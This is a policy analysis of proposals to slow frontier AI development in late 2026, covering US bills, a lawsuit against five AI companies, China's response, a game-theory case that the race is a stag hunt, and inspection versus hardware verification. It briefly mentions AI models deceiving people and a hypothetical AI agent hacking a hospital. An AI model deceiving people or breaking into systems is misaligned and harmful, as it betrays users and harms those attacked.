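Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called in September for the country to "slow down the pace of development". The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause on advanced AI should top the party's agenda "on day 1" (Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

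Republican leaders have been open to milder rules. John Thune, the Senate majority leader until January, said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" but wanted a light touch. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have a bill that would require frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress "may need to do something", but stressed corporate responsibility and existing guardrails.

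The most detailed proposal for a slowdown comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), their bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and obtain approval before release.

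Companies normally gain when an agency is slow to write its rules, but under this bill they could not resume work until the agency had finished writing them. They would therefore have a strong reason to help it open quickly, and perhaps to press it for weak rules. Even with broad support, Congress took more than 14 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to create the Department of Homeland Security, so the pause could easily last two years.

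On 7 December, Senator Elissa Slotkin joined the calls for a pause. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she wants an immediate stop to development of the most advanced models, construction of new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China. *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026) adds that her plan includes an AI Bill of Rights. The three bans would work at different speeds. A ban on development would slow companies at once, while a ban on construction would take longer because they could keep using the data centres they already own.

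Any of these bills would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. If everyone voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, including many Republicans. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Unless Trump or many Republicans change their minds, a compulsory pause is therefore unlikely to become law before the next president takes office in January 2029. At the pace METR measured, models' time horizons would grow about a hundredfold between the first day of the new Congress and that date.

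Slotkin's other idea could happen much sooner. Slotkin (2026) calls a Joint Committee on AI "the first step", modelled on the committee that oversaw nuclear energy from 1946. The nuclear committee was unusual because it could send bills to both chambers. The House and Senate can create a joint committee by a resolution that does not go to the president. The AI committee could summon executives and draft a pause in detail, so that a bill was ready if an incident suddenly created enough support to pass it. This would keep the option of a pause open, and Thune might support it.

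Three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, are also starting an AI safety caucus. One of the Democrats, George Whitesides, rejects the "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI. His position suggests that some Democrats would settle for a bill requiring testing and incident reports, which would also be easier for Trump to sign. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will pass anything strict, because the AI industry funds so many of its members.

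### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

A court would not need the president's approval to order a slowdown. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

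Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the AI companies being sued are building systems they do not understand and cannot reliably control, while admitting that these systems could cause a catastrophe. Much of its evidence comes from the defendants, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The law it relies on lets California judges order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices challenged in the complaint include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

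A judge could in principle issue a temporary order within months. The nonprofits would first have to show they were likely to win, and under this law a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry under a statute more often used against misleading advertising, when Congress has chosen not to act. The companies would appeal at once. Even a final victory would bind only the defendants, which include most of the leading American developers but no Chinese ones.

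If the suit survives the early stages, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about risk, which could help legislators even if the nonprofits lose. But executives may stop giving warnings if they see them used as grounds for a shutdown. The Alliance for Secure AI, a member of the coalition, declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban in September because it wanted "a more measured approach", but in November it went to court for a freeze.

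The dates below are rough estimates, and they assume that Trump does not change his mind unless the row says otherwise.

| Route in the United States | What it could achieve | Earliest realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order | Limits on release or foreign access; perhaps limits on training | Any time, if Trump changes his mind |
| Joint Committee on AI | Hearings and a bill ready to pass, but no slowdown | Early 2027 |
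| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Federal oversight of frontier developers, but no slowdown | 2027 |
| Sanders-Casar bill or Slotkin's pause | A stop to advanced development | 2029 |
| Lawsuit, temporary order | A freeze at five companies until trial or appeal | Mid-2027, with low probability |
| Lawsuit, final judgment | A lasting freeze at the same companies | Several years |

### What China has and has not rejected

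Opponents of an American slowdown say China would use the time to catch up. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would therefore tell the new department to seek such an agreement. Sanders also wants one, and Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

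Beijing's first public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that, besides asking the industry to slow down, Amodei used the essay to ask Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

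China was thus responding to a plan in which everyone slows down and the United States keeps its lead. Its answer is weak evidence of how it would respond to an equal slowdown, which no American government has offered. Chinese leaders have shown faint signs of interest in the risks themselves. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks", and President Xi Jinping wants a global framework for governing AI, but neither has publicly agreed to slow down.

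Amodei has since said that he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but he thinks this is unlikely. His fallback is to slow China with chip controls so that democracies can slow down without falling behind. These controls make a global pause harder to agree on, because each new one gives Beijing another reason to see American talk of safety as a way to hold China back.

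*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests a way to reduce that suspicion. If rivals believe that powerful AI will let the United States dominate them, they may take extreme action to prevent it, even if they are wrong. The United States could try to show that it would not use such AI to threaten them. It could do this without slowing down, and if it succeeded, a later agreement might be easier to reach.

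A hotline for AI incidents would be a more modest step that would not restrict AI training. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could call to explain that nobody had ordered an attack and share what it knew about stopping the agent. This would lower the risk of retaliation and give officials on both sides practice in discussing AI failures.

Britain's proposal is broader but still mild. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a convenient place to start because the United States and China are both members. But it cannot enforce its members' promises, and the four subjects are closer to transparency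 measures than to restrictions on development.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much more ambitious plan, described in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States, China and other major powers. Several companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year. They would publish everything except the model weights so that outsiders could check their work. The plan spreads power among more countries and companies because its six authors also worry about a single country or company controlling superintelligence.

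### Why the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that comparing such a deal to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does, may make the problem look harder than it is, because the winner of a race to superintelligence might also die from it. The common view that a deal is hopeless often rests on this comparison.

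His example has two countries. If only yours races, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent, and your country leads the world if humanity survives. If only your rival races, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and your rival leads if humanity survives. If neither races, the chance of extinction is 10 percent, and if humanity survives, the two countries share the future in some way.

Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a surviving world it leads at 1, and a shared surviving world at *u*. If its rival is going to hold back, racing is worth 0.5 to the country and holding back is worth 0.9*u*, so holding back is better when *u* is above about 0.56. A country that considers a shared world a little more than half as good as one it leads therefore has a selfish reason to hold back if its rival will, even without a treaty or any penalty for racing.

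To fill in the rest of the game, two more numbers are needed. Let a shared world be worth 0.7 and a world led by your rival 0.3, and suppose that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first. Your results are then:

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| You race | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Each side does best to show restraint if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will wait for the stag if he expects the other to wait too, but will chase a hare if he expects to be abandoned. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and both sides prefer mutual restraint.

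If a shared world were worth only 0.5, mutual restraint would be worth 0.45. Each country would still prefer that to a race, worth 0.31, but would do even better by racing alone, worth 0.50, which makes this a true prisoner's dilemma. Which of the two games governments face can therefore depend on how much each values a world it does not dominate, and diplomacy can affect that.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* finds the same contrast in nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that gets them first can take something from a country without them. Under a few assumptions, using them is more like a stag hunt, because neither side wants to start a war that destroys both.

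A stag hunt still requires trust. With the numbers in the table, holding back is the better choice only if you think your rival is at least 59 percent likely to hold back too. Carlsmith points out that expectations can be self-fulfilling. If American leaders keep saying that China will certainly cheat, Chinese leaders have more reason to expect a race and prepare for one. A credible sign of restraint gives them less reason to do so.

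Disbelief in the danger is harder to deal with. A leader who puts the risk of extinction from racing at 5 percent and is sure of winning would value racing at 0.95 whatever the rival does, and a shared world at no more than 0.7 even if it were perfectly safe. Such a leader would reject even an agreement that nobody could break. Trump has called the danger a hoax and said the United States leads China "by a lot", so his public position is close to this one, and better verification alone would not change it.

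Countries are more inclined to race when they are confident of winning or doubt the risk, and a country that is behind is less confident of winning. China might therefore gain more from a shared slowdown than the United States would, as long as the terms did not keep it permanently in second place. The example also leaves out other countries, companies with their own interests, and leaders who lose elections. One determined racer can be enough to make a shared slowdown fail.

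The danger of a race could also be greater than the table assumes. If the two countries' safety efforts failed independently and both countries raced, the chance that at least one country caused extinction would be 80 percent. Racing would then be worth 0.13 if the rival also raced, hardly more than the 0.12 from holding back. Carlsmith notes that in some versions of the game, mutual restraint is the only rational outcome.

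### Inspectors or instruments

The good outcome in a stag hunt depends in practice on verification, because each side needs to be fairly sure that the other will cooperate. The START treaties, which Barnett cites as a precedent, relied on in-person inspections of military sites. Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety call for similar inspections for AI in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

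Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and they could question staff. Many companies already log experiments and record employees' screens, so much of the equipment exists. Inspectors could use AI to search these records for possible violations. Separate checks, much like those in Scher and colleagues' plan, would help reveal undeclared data centres.

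The alternative is to build checks into the hardware. Chips could report their location or produce records showing how a developer used them, ideally without revealing the model or the data. Such tools would suit countries that distrust each other, but they are not yet dependable enough for a government to base its security on them.

| | Human inspectors | Hardware-based checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Could begin soon after an agreement, with existing records | Simple location reports are close; private and trustworthy records of training may take years |
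| What they can detect | What researchers are trying to do, including small changes in training methods | Where chips are and roughly what they are doing |
| Intrusiveness | Very high, because a rival's inspectors see code and research plans | Lower, if the checks reveal only whether a company complied |
| Main political objection | Loss of trade and military secrets | Neither side may trust equipment that the other designed or controls |

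Choussat and Khoja reply to the objection about secrets by saying that AI companies already leak them. Staff change jobs, publish papers and can be bribed or coerced, and state hackers can steal much of the rest. This is a fair point about today's companies, but it is less persuasive as a basis for a treaty, because a government that knows a rival steals some of its secrets may still refuse to give that rival official access. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, since an inspector who reads a developer's code may learn how to build the next model, while counting warheads teaches an inspector very little about how to build them.

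Carlsmith sees the same problem arising when a slowdown should ease. Within one country, a developer can show a neutral regulator why its next model is safe, and the regulator can keep the details from competitors. No regulator is neutral between the United States and China. If reviewers from both countries have to judge each safety case, the leading country must reveal the methods that give it the lead, and those methods could then help secret projects. The AI Futures Project's plan accepts this disclosure and makes nearly everything public, which security officials in the leading country would find very hard to accept.

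Stopping everyone would avoid these reviews, but it could not last indefinitely. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If the leaders stopped improving, a hidden project with a tenth of their computing power could match them in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but Carlsmith still doubts that controls on chips could hold for decades. He concludes that they could hold for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer. A slowdown until 2040 would have to last about 13 years, so it would need more than chip controls.

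It is probably most practical to start with human inspectors and add instruments later. Choussat and Khoja expect inspectors to give engineers enough time to develop better hardware checks. A first agreement could also be less intrusive than their full plan. For example, inspectors might see only the largest jobs on each company's chips and not the rest of its research. That would give weaker assurance, but a government does not need certainty to judge whether its rival is more than 59 percent likely to cooperate.

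### How likely is a treaty or a pause?

People who propose a slowdown do not generally expect one soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan for 2040, told Axios it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Carlsmith considers it "decently likely" that governments will adopt domestic rules with real force as AI becomes more clearly transformative, and that some of these rules will target loss of control. He is not sure they would be strict enough to work, and he thinks cooperation between rival powers is the hardest part. O'Connor expects Congress to act on safety next year but thinks its measures will likely be tests and transparency reports.

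Anthropic's share price is a crude measure of whether investors expect a slowdown. The shares began trading a week after the lawsuit and were well above their offer price at the end of November. Investors would hardly have paid that much if they had expected a court or Congress to stop frontier development for years. They may still have expected a short pause, which might cost the company little.

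All of these forecasts could change quickly. Choussat and Khoja think political will could appear suddenly if AI caused mass unemployment or put weapons of mass destruction in more hands. Carlsmith makes a similar argument from the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people against a threat they took seriously. He argues that people who call a slowdown impossible tend to assume that politics will stay as it is, though he does not claim that AI will prompt a similar response. Since the Allies acted after they had been attacked, the comparison also supports Barnett's worry that governments may find the will to act only when it is too late.

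### When a slowdown could do harm

Carlsmith supports working towards restraint, but he describes several ways it could make things worse. His greatest concern is concentrated power. He worries less about a domestic regulator because it can stop a model without owning one, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Countries have no neutral referee between them, which creates pressure to merge development into one international project or to let one dominant country impose limits on everyone else. Whoever controlled that project or led that country could gain more power than any government has had.

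Strict enforcement has a similar danger, because governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls extremely scary to be confident that nobody anywhere was improving algorithms in secret. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do and giving their powers an expiry date. He also says that an unrestrained race may concentrate power in a company or government too, and that a slowdown would give people more time to prevent it. Whether restraint helps or hurts on balance therefore depends on its design. The AI Futures Project insists on many companies in many countries partly to avoid the worst version.

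Delay would also mean more deaths if safe superintelligence would save lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of delay is worth it as long as safety research lowers the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point that year. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years but not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive now, would accept a delay of a few years at most.

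The last worry is that governments would handle a slowdown badly. Carlsmith warns that a badly designed or badly timed slowdown could cause backlash or divide the parties without making anyone safer. The bills now before Congress show how that might happen. Sanders and Casar would ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, including the capacity to deceive humans. Models already on sale can deceive people, so the ban, read literally, might outlaw products that millions use at work, although Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. Voters who tell pollsters they support a pause have not been asked to give up those products.

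A pause that Democrats passed almost alone would also be an obvious target for repeal, and companies would spend heavily on the effort. A later Congress might then hesitate to try again, even with a better plan and stronger evidence. Carlsmith prefers rules that specify from the start what a developer must show to continue, partly because he thinks governments are more likely to adopt restraints that include conditions for lifting them.
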